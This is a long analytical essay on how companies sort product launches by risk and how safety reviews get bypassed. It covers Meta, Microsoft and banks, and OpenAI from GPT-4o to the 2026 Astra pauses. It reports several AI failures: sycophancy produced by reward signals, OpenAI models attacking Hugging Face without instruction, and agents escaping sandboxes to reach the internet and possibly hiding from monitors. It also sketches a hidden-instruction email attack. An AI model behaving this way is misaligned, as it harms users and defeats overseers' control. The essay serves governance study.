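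Meta had already automated some of this work by reusing decisions from earlier reviews of similar projects. It had also built privacy rules into its infrastructure with tools such as Policy Zones, which restricts data to the purposes Meta has allowed. Like Google's safer defaults, Policy Zones doesn't depend on what a product team writes on a form.

### A questionnaire and an instant decision

According to internal documents that NPR obtained, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, get an "instant decision" listing the areas of risk and the requirements the project had to meet. Before launching, the team would verify that it had met them. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, such as those with new risks or those whose teams wanted more advice.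 Meta expanded the new process through April and May 2025.

Suppose a team wants to let people share their location in a group chat. The system might require the team to leave the feature off by default, delete locations after a day and exclude younger teenagers. The team makes these changes, confirms them and launches. A human reviewer might also have asked whether someone could use the feature to track a former partner. Under the new process, that question comes up only if somebody thought of it when writing the rules, or if the team asks for a human reviewer's opinion.

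If the 90% figure applied evenly to the 1,400 monthly privacy reviews, about 1,260 a month would be automated and 140 would go to specialists. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and integrity. Users in the European Union might notice less of a change, because decisions about products and data there would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

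Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said staff had looked at the decisions they kept making, written down the ones they could settle in advance, and had software apply them. One example was a set of rules for deleting data. Any issue that the system flagged or the rules didn't cover would go to a person.

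Sherman's explanation is plausible but doesn't settle the dispute. Writing a decision down once is usually better than relying on 50 reviewers to remember it. But his example ended with a final human review, whereas Meta told NPR about auditing automated decisions on projects that people had not assessed, so some projects launch without human review. Sherman also said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, so the plan included sensitive areas from the beginning, even if the software handled only their simpler questions.

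### What the critics feared

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, thought there was room to streamline reviews but warned that quality would suffer if the company went too far. He told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He had seen self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", and Waldman found something similar in his research on privacy staff.

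Meta says that privacy is a core part of how it evaluates its engineering teams, and Krieger may not know how those evaluations have changed since he left. But Meta also judges product teams on how quickly they launch. If an engineer could answer a question in two ways, and one answer would delay the launch by three weeks, the engineer has an incentive to choose the other.

Current and former employees who spoke anonymously had similar concerns. One former executive said that launching more products with less scrutiny and opposition meant "you're creating higher risks". Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating because outsiders examine each new Meta product closely and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. These people knew the reviews well, though some may also have been defending their own jobs or former colleagues.

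Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She said that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time, but that people must check the systems. EPIC, an American privacy group, argued in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on who will use a product and whom it will affect. The evidence doesn't support a claim this strong, since human reviewers also miss such risks and nobody has published a comparison of AI and human review at Meta.

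### Staff cuts and the missing results

In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 risk staff, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). The article also mentioned reports that executives were frustrated with the team for slowing product development. AI would now review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would continue to review high-risk or novel products.

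Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for Meta's products, told employees that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" had made results more accurate and reliable. Meta had earlier reported that more than 3,000 people worked mainly on privacy, so 100 people was a small share of the total, though it may have been a much larger share of the reviewers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) reported that Meta declined to say how many people it had laid off or how many still worked on privacy compliance.

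Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, gave a fuller account the following March. AI now fills in documents, lists the requirements that apply and scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases it does a "first pass", then experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Manual work is meant to be "the fallback". Like Microsoft's SDL, the scans can catch problems well before launch.

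Protti claimed "dramatically better outcomes" but published no error rates or audit results, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta is catching more problems than it used to or only finishing more reviews. He also didn't say whether experts check every first pass or only some, or whether they do it before launch.

No regulator appears to have publicly approved or challenged the automated process. Bloomberg Government noted that there is little precedent for how regulators view automated tools at a company under this kind of order. A lawyer it interviewed expected that the company, not the vendor of the tools, would probably remain responsible for mistakes. Meta has meanwhile disputed who oversees the privacy settlement. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction.

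Some evidence about the automated reviews may come from outside assessors. An independent assessor examines Meta's privacy programme, and a board committee hears about the assessment at least quarterly. In August 2026 a judge approved a settlement between Meta and 29 states over alleged harms to children and teenagers, which Meta denied. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children and Teens* (2026), an independent auditor will evaluate the youth-safety measures Meta agreed to and publish summaries. If a launch breaks one of those measures, the auditor might discover that the automated review missed it. But the auditor's job is to check those measures, and many launches don't involve them.

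### How to sort launches by risk

Risk tiering starts with intake questions, which work best when they are about facts. A product team that has to say whether its feature is low-risk is making the judgement that reviewers were supposed to make. The team can more easily say whether people under 18 can use the feature or whether it records location, and someone can check those answers against the code.

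Microsoft sorts its generative AI products in roughly this way. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a small set of "fact-based questions", after which a system automatically sends employees to the requirements that apply. Microsoft also added checks that the resulting assessments suit the product. It reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026.

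A tiering scheme also needs triggers, which are conditions that send a launch to closer review. Microsoft has a separate Sensitive Uses review for any AI product whose foreseeable use or misuse could have one of these effects:

- It could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as a system that decides who gets health care first might.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. Microsoft's example is a system that gives safety alerts in industrial workplaces.
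- It could restrict human rights, for instance if cameras that analyse images in public spaces discouraged people from assembling.

Product teams must notify Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI of such uses, according to the company's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission. Microsoft defined the triggers by harm to people, not by particular technologies, so they can apply to products nobody had imagined at the time. But they are harder to apply than factual questions because someone has to foresee how people will use the product.

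Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, nearly a quarter of the just over 1,900 it has received since 2019. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents, systems that operate a computer, or other software acting with some autonomy. Nearly 30% were products that Microsoft built for a particular customer. Microsoft's breakdown gives the subjects of the cases but not how many it changed or refused. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that the company said it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications.

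Someone also has to assign each launch to a tier. According to the documents NPR saw, Meta's product teams had much of the say in whether to seek human review, while Sherman emphasised that the system itself sends difficult issues to people. A company could combine the two by letting a product team move its launch to a stricter tier but allowing only the central reviewers to move it to a more lenient one. This would prevent the team from excusing itself from a review.

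American banks have a longer history of sorting by risk. They use statistical models to predict, for example, which borrowers will fail to repay. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It tells banks to match their oversight of a model to its "materiality", which depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output affects the bank's decisions. A model that helps set aside money for losses on $20 billion of mortgages would rank high on both, while one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch on Monday would rank low.

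Each bank assigns its own tiers, which creates a temptation to call a model immaterial. The guidance therefore also calls for "effective challenge" from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. Woods wanted similar qualities in a safety organisation. Internal auditors then check whether the whole arrangement works, without repeating the experts' reviews.

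The guidance isn't binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems. AI companies can still borrow from the guidance, especially its treatment of low-risk models. A bank may apply little oversight to an immaterial model, but it should still know the model exists, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

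### When sorting catches more than a brief look at everything

Whether tiering makes launches safer depends mostly on how well a company sorts them. Suppose a company has 1,000 launches in a year, 50 of them dangerous, and its reviewers have 2,000 hours. If they spend two hours on each launch and catch half of the dangerous ones, they stop 25.

Now suppose they choose 100 launches and spend 20 hours on each. This takes the same 2,000 hours, but the longer reviews catch 90% of the dangerous launches they cover. The other 900 launches go out without a review. The number caught is

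dangerous launches caught = 50 × share that sorting finds × 0.9

If sorting sends 80% of the dangerous launches to close review, reviewers see 40 of them and catch 36, which is 11 more than before. The advantage disappears if the sorting is much worse:

| Share of dangerous launches that sorting finds | Dangerous launches in close review | Caught | Compared with 25 from short reviews |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
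| 80% | 40 | 36 | 11 more |
| 70% | 35 | 31.5 | 6.5 more |
| 56% | 28 | 25.2 | About the same |
| 40% | 20 | 18 | 7 fewer |
| 10%, the same as choosing at random | 5 | 4.5 | 20.5 fewer |

Tiering therefore catches fewer dangerous launches than giving every launch a short review if sorting finds less than about 56% of them (the short review's 50% catch rate divided by the long review's 90%). If two-hour reviews caught 70% of dangerous launches, sorting would have to find about 78% for tiering to do as well. A company with good short reviews should be slower to give them up than one whose reviewers mostly skim forms.

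The example is unfair to Meta in one respect, because Meta's automated route still sets requirements. If those requirements prevented 20% of the dangerous launches that sorting missed, tiering would do better than short reviews as long as sorting found more than about 43% of dangerous launches. This is a good argument for combining enabling with gatekeeping, since better tools in the automated route reduce the harm from sorting mistakes.

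The calculation leaves out time and severity. Under tiering, 900 launches avoid the queue that can form at a manual gate, which may be very valuable to the company. The calculation also treats all dangerous launches as equal. Sorting would score 90% if it found 45 minor privacy faults and missed five launches that could cause deaths, even though that result would be a failure.

### Checking the fast lane

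A company can't know its sorting rate unless it checks launches that passed quickly. It can check a random sample, but it learns less from one when dangerous launches are rare.

If the company in the example found another 200 hours, it could give ten of the 900 fast-lane launches a full review. If sorting sent 80% of dangerous launches to full review, ten of the 900 would be dangerous, and the sample would contain none of them about nine times in ten. If it sent only 50%, 25 would be dangerous, and the sample would still contain none nearly eight times in ten. A clean audit is therefore likely in either case, although the first scheme catches 36 dangerous launches and the second catches only 22 or 23, fewer than the short reviews did. When Meta reports that it audits automated decisions, the number it samples matters as much as whether it audits them at all.

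Testing the sorting on launches already known to be dangerous would be more informative. Meta could collect 50 past launches that caused serious problems, answer the intake questions as the product teams would have at the time, and count how many the system sends to close review. Meta's privacy red team, which imitates people trying to get round the company's controls, could also submit realistic but dangerous proposals and see how the system sorts them. Neither test would reveal much about dangers that nobody has recognised yet.

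Another disadvantage of audits after launch is that users encounter a problem before an auditor finds it. This may be acceptable for a confusing privacy setting that an engineer can correct the next day, but much less so for a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, since the company can't take back the copies.

### Why dangerous launches pass as routine

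Product teams supply most of the information used for sorting, and they can mislead reviewers without deliberately relabelling a launch. A team that has worked on a feature for six months knows what it is for and may not think about what else people could do with it. If the team has to state on a form whether the feature collects new data about teenagers, it might truthfully answer no because the feature uses data that another product already collects. The reviewer would want to know about that use, but the question covers only collection.

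New hazards are even harder to catch, because people write intake questions about problems they have seen before. When Facebook decided in 2017 to count an emoji reaction as five likes, a form might have asked about new personal data, new users or changes to the rules on content, and the answer to each would have been no. Sherman promised that people will handle whatever the rules don't cover, but they can do so only if the system can detect that a project falls outside the rules.

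Microsoft responded by starting an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025. Its staff examine new capabilities, such as an AI system's memory of past conversations or its ability to operate a computer, before the company has a formal policy on them. They can advise the teams building these products and suggest new requirements, which should shorten how long the questions stay out of date. The programme needs specialists who have time to investigate, and they may look underused until something new appears.

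Small changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose a company offers an AI assistant that summarises email. In April it starts drafting replies, in May it starts remembering details from old messages, and in June it starts sending routine replies without asking. Each change looks modest beside the previous month's version, and nobody reviews the combination because no single launch introduced it. But by June a stranger could send an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant reply with private information from the user's old messages.

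To prevent this, a company can compare each change with the last version that reviewers examined closely, instead of last month's version. The assistant would then return to close review by June at the latest, because it had gained three abilities since anyone studied it. The bank guidance similarly recommends further analysis when a bank uses a model for more than its original purpose, and it asks banks to consider the combined risk of models that depend on each other or share data and assumptions.

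A product's risk can change even when its own team changes nothing. Many AI products rely on a model that another team maintains, and a new version may be able to carry out plans that the old one couldn't finish. If reviewers put the email assistant in the lowest tier because the old model was bad at following long instructions, that reason no longer applies once the company replaces the model. Reviewers then need to sort the assistant again, along with every other product that uses that model.

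## The OpenAI and Microsoft safety board: how reviews are bypassed

Sorting launches by risk works only if the launches go through review. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to check OpenAI's most capable models before release. The following year, Microsoft reportedly tested one of those models on the public without the board's approval.

Microsoft had worked with OpenAI since 2019. It supplied the computers on which OpenAI developed its models and used those models in its own products. Microsoft (2023) described the joint review in a policy statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. For each review, staff wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including by having people attack the model. Microsoft then ran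 a second review of the finished product, when it could add protections such as content filters and measure whether they worked.

This gate was backed by testing, and Microsoft said the companies had used it for several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft's description doesn't cover what happened if the two companies disagreed or how the safety board would learn of a release that nobody had submitted.

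OpenAI's directors also needed to know about these reviews. They ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and they could dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that this structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

### What happened in 2022 and 2023

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, without their knowledge and before OpenAI had released the model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the safety board.

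The directors found out by chance. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker's account, in which an employee pulled McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, recalled that it was "kind of completely ignored". Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* relays an earlier Wall Street Journal report that gave much the same account.

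Microsoft first told The New York Times that the tests had not used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had. It is less clear what Altman knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. If Altman had not yet heard about the test, he was not concealing it when he didn't mention it at the meeting. But at least one employee knew enough to call it a breach, and the directors had not been told through any official channel.

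*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a second episode from that winter, summarising an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. This remains an allegation about a conversation. Even if Altman was mistaken about the other two, the directors would have been relying on approvals that did not exist.

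In 2023, there was a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, kept screenshots of messages in which Altman reportedly said the legal team had decided that GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety board review. Windows Central reports that the company's lead counsel contradicted this.

Murati repeated the claim under oath in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, an early funder of the company. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that when lawyers asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Lenz relays a Reuters report that she also said Altman's account and that of Jason Kwon, the lawyer, "were not the same thing". Her second answer is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because two people can give different accounts of a legal opinion without either lying.

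Murati now runs a rival AI company, but she is not simply a hostile witness. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust among* reports that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors to justify removing him.

Musk's lawyer went further and argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The quoted answers from Murati's testimony don't establish this, because they concern what Altman told her. David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, assumed the lawyer's facts were true and told the jury that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. On those facts he seems right, since the directors could not learn from a safe result whether the next model had been reviewed.

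The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Toner later said he had repeatedly given them "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with its safety practices and followed a "breakdown in communications" (Fortune, 2023). The two accounts overlap, because Toner's complaint was about what Altman told the directors, which she said left them unable to judge how well the safety processes worked.

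The law firm WilmerHale examined 30,000 documents for a review of the dismissal. The published summary, quoted in Fortune (2024), attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman. DW reported that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman in court whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied, "I do not think so." This general denial does not address the three accounts individually.

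### Ways round a review

In the India test, Microsoft bypassed the safety board in the simplest way, by skipping the review. It could do so because it had the model, the search engine and the users. No form or committee can prevent this if the people who want to launch a product can also turn it on themselves.

A company can also give a release a label that makes it sound minor. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", and Toner says the directors had no warning. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that they had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account agrees with Toner's. Neither said the label was why the directors weren't told, though a preview might not have seemed important enough for a board meeting.

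A reasonable argument for previews is that real users find faults that testers miss. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi as saying in 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". Microsoft also says its Bing chatbot went through several rounds of attack testing before a limited preview, which would make that preview an extra precaution. A preview bypasses review when the label exempts the product from a check and the public is as exposed as it would be in a full launch.

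Disputes about whether a model counts as new can be hard to settle. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without its usual safety report, a critic told CyberScoop that this made little sense for a model the company was advertising as a kind of successor. OpenAI said its rules required a new report only if a release might plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards did not cover. OpenAI may have read the rule correctly, but the rule left the company to decide whether its own model was new enough to count.

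Another method is to send the product to review and then change what the reviewers wrote. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two reviewers at Google had recommended against releasing Bard, the company's chatbot, and that their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks, and said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether it should go ahead. Someone reading the final document would have seen a completed assessment with no sign of the disagreement over release.

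The last route is to use a model inside the company, where rules about releases don't apply. This often isn't evasion, because it breaks no rule. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were in a test environment, so a board that reviewed only releases would not have reviewed them.

### When a bypass pays

A simple condition, invented here as an illustration, helps to explain why people go round a review. For the team that wants to launch, a bypass pays when

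delay cost + expected loss from a veto > expected penalty + benefits found only on the reviewed path

Suppose a team faces a four-week review, and each week of delay costs it $200,000, or $800,000 in all. There is also a 10% chance that the reviewers will refuse a launch worth $5 million, an expected loss of $500,000. If the team bypasses the review, there is a 25% chance that someone will notice and that it will cost the team $2 million, an expected penalty of $500,000. The team would also give up $300,000 in benefits that come only with review, such as ready-made safeguards and help from specialists. The expected cost is therefore $1.3 million with the review and $800,000 without it, so the team saves $500,000 on average by bypassing it.

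If the safety team cuts the review to one week, the delay costs $0.2 million. The left side falls to 0.7, so the team being reviewed does better by going through the review.

| Term | Value at the start, $ million | Effect of enabling | Effect of stricter gatekeeping |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Delay cost | 0.8 | Lowers it | Raises it, unless reviewers are quick |
| Expected loss from a veto | 0.5 | Lowers it, if earlier tests let the team fix faults | Raises it |
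| Expected penalty | 0.5 | Little change | Raises it, if the company finds and punishes bypasses |
| Benefits of the reviewed path | 0.3 | Raises them | Little change |

A company could keep the four-week delay and still get the same result. The expected penalty would have to exceed $1 million, so the chance of discovery would have to rise from 25% to more than 50%.

The condition also shows that faster reviews alone are not enough. If a launch is so risky that it has a 30% chance of being refused, the expected loss from a veto is now $1.5 million. Even with a one-week review, the left side of the condition is 1.7 and the right side is 0.8. The company would need to catch more than 70% of bypasses to keep this launch in the review. Faster reviews and better tools bring in ordinary launches, but the teams whose launches most need review also have the most to gain from avoiding it.

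In India, Microsoft may have faced almost no penalty, if Hilton is right that people ignored the breach. OpenAI was poorly placed to impose one, because a safety board made up of two companies has little power over the one that funds the other. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023.

People don't always make this calculation. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute was about whether the model needed a review, and a clear written rule would have done more to settle it than a larger penalty.

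### What intervention does to effort

Even when teams come to the review, the reviewer depends on them for good information. Aghion and Tirole, who distinguished formal from real authority, also modeled how a superior's interventions affect what information a subordinate bothers to gather.

In a simple version of their model, a subordinate looks for a good project. Effort, written *e*, is the chance of finding one, and it costs e²/2, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. The subordinate gains 1 if the project goes ahead. With probability *E*, the superior investigates successfully and makes the choice alone, in which case the subordinate's work changes nothing. The part of the subordinate's expected payoff that depends on effort is

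(1 − E) × e − e²/2

A little more effort brings an extra benefit of 1 − E and an extra cost of *e*. The subordinate stops where the two are equal:

e = 1 − E

When the superior intervenes 70% of the time instead of 20%, the subordinate's effort falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The chance that the subordinate's findings decide the matter falls further, from 64% (0.8 × 0.8) to 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

More intervention by the superior can therefore leave an organisation less informed. If E is the chance that the superior intervenes, the chance that the decision is based on someone's research is E + (1 − E)², which is 84% when E is 20%, 75% when E is 50%, and 79% when E is 70%. On these assumptions, the chance is lowest when the superior intervenes often enough to discourage the subordinate from doing research but not often enough to make up for the lost work.

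This describes Facebook's integrity teams fairly well. An engineer who had watched Zuckerberg weaken Sparing Sharing had less reason to spend six months on the next idea.

The analogy is much weaker for a safety team reviewing a product launch. In Aghion and Tirole's model, no project goes ahead if neither person learns anything, because a project picked blindly could be very bad. A product team that has learned nothing about a model's dangers will usually ship it. The product team also gains from launching, so it may not want to find a reason to stop, and leaving it alone does not change that.

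The reviewer's power also differs from that of the superior in the model, who chooses another project, because a reviewer with a veto can only stop or change the one under review. If reviewers refuse any launch that arrives without test results, more intervention could make the product team work harder. Microsoft's security reviewers asked which communication protocols a team had fuzzed, so teams that expected the question had good reason to do the fuzzing. The warning drawn from the model applies more to reviewers who decide regardless of what the team has found.

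### Making a bypass harder

The most direct remedy for skipped reviews is a release system that blocks unapproved launches. Before a model could answer requests from outside the company, the software that runs it would check for a signed approval for that exact version. OpenAI's Control Room already does something similar internally by cutting off research jobs that lack permission to continue. To work in India, the check would have had to run on Microsoft's systems too, and removing it would have had to require both companies' agreement.

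Such a lock should depend on who can access the model, not on what the release is called. If it applied to "launches" but exempted "experiments", teams would call more of their releases experiments. It would also need an emergency override, for instance to replace a model that had started leaking private data, and the directors should be able to see a record of each use. The lock would not have helped with the reviewers' document at Google, because it can check whether an approval exists but not whether the assessment behind it is honest.

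Direct access to the review records would help directors catch false or mistaken claims of approval. With it, Toner could have quickly checked whether the safety board had approved the three GPT-4 enhancements. The records should also keep the reviewers' original recommendation beside any later edits, so that directors could see what had changed and ask why.

OpenAI moved partly in this direction in December 2023 with a plan, quoted by ETV Bharat, to send safety reports to the company's leaders and directors at the same time. The leaders would make the decisions, but the directors could reverse them, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* later reported that a committee of directors would have the power to stop a release over safety concerns.

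These changes make the directors less dependent on the chief executive, but they would not have alerted the directors to the India test, because a launch that skips the review produces no report to send. The directors also need a list of the models that people outside the company can use, taken automatically from the computers that run them. Someone can then compare that list with the approvals, and any listed model without an approval needs an explanation.

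Until a company has such a list, its directors may have to rely on employees, as McCauley did. The employee who spoke to her had to recognise the breach, find a director and take the risk of mentioning it. A company can make this easier by forbidding retaliation and naming a director whom staff can contact without going through their managers. Managers can otherwise interfere, as at Wells Fargo, where Tolstedt told a regional leader to stop talking to the bank's chief risk officer. Even with these protections, reports tend to come after the launch, and the system fails when nobody outside the product team knows enough to object.

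### Reviewing internal use

These remedies don't cover internal use if they apply only to releases, so internal use needs its own review. OpenAI's alignment evaluation before internal use and Anthropic's 14-day wait are both gates at a stage that a safety board probably would not have reviewed a few years earlier.

The incentives work against the rule. A research team that gets a better model two weeks sooner can use it on everything it does, so a delay holds back all of its work. Customers and journalists can't see internal use, so a violation is unlikely to be discovered unless the company monitors for it. The people who would enforce the rule may also want to use the model themselves.

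A sensible review would therefore depend on what the model can do in the proposed use. Suppose a researcher wants a new model to tidy up training code overnight. If it can only suggest changes, a colleague can read them in the morning, and approval might take an hour. If it can run the code, use the company's passwords and reach the internet, it could do serious damage before anyone checks on it, and the company should test it about as carefully as it would before an outside release.

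The approval would have to cover that particular access and lapse if the access changed. Otherwise a team could get permission in March for a model to suggest code, then give the same model control of a training run in May. A system like Control Room could enforce this by refusing any job that requires more access than the reviewers approved. The researcher would then find out immediately that the new job needs a review, and the safety team would not have to rely on word of mouth to learn about it.

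## Release decisions at OpenAI from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership makes release decisions on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release until the company resolves any safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. Someone still has to judge whether a risk is small enough, and competition can affect that judgment. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas its previous policy had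 ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

These rules date from April 2025, when OpenAI announced them in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but called the Preparedness Framework the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). It was still linking to the April 2025 version in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra. By early December, the company did not appear to have published the revision it promised in August, which is to cover training as well as release.

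### Two launches of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post, citing unnamed people, reported that staff had about a week to run the Preparedness Framework's tests before a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A week would have left little time to investigate a bad result. OpenAI did not announce its Safety and Security Committee until later in May, after the release, so the committee could not have delayed the launch.

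A year later, testers had doubts about the model itself. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them, even when they were angry or about to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

In reinforcement learning, an answer's score combines several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

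Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. The main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the signal based on users' votes gives the candid answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the rating, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If its share falls to 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.

Before the release, the model generally did well on standard tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged user trials partly by thumbs-up votes. The same kind of signal had probably helped cause the fault, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval.

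Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly reported. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a model, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to decide whether to launch.

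OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI did not name whoever made the decision or estimate the effects of a delay, but waiting would probably have done little harm, because users already had a working version of GPT-4o.

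OpenAI then promised to treat deception, false statements, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even if user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned optional early trials for some models.

The new rule addresses the mistake by letting a tester's doubt count before anyone has measured the problem. It is looser than a launch-blocking criterion because OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or how strongly, so a product team can still argue that a particular doubt isn't serious enough. A stricter rule based on a fixed score would have missed the fault in April because nobody was measuring sycophancy.

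### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while the company was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks and had reduced some safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

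OpenAI immediately barred its frontier models from any research-cluster job that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then restored the work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

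Separate evidence about Astra led OpenAI to add restrictions. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI applied these restrictions when it only suspected that Astra had reached Critical, which was more cautious than the framework's wording required.

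It also changed what staff should do when the evidence is unclear. When the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The engineers who wanted photographs of Columbia's wing, by contrast, had to show that there was a danger before anyone would act.

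When a model in training reached the internet in September, the monitor caught it quickly, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Mint does not give the alert's priority, so the 30-minute rule may not have applied. After the run stopped, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

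That pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The pause was evidently useful, but the statement does not rule out a route that takes some effort to exploit.

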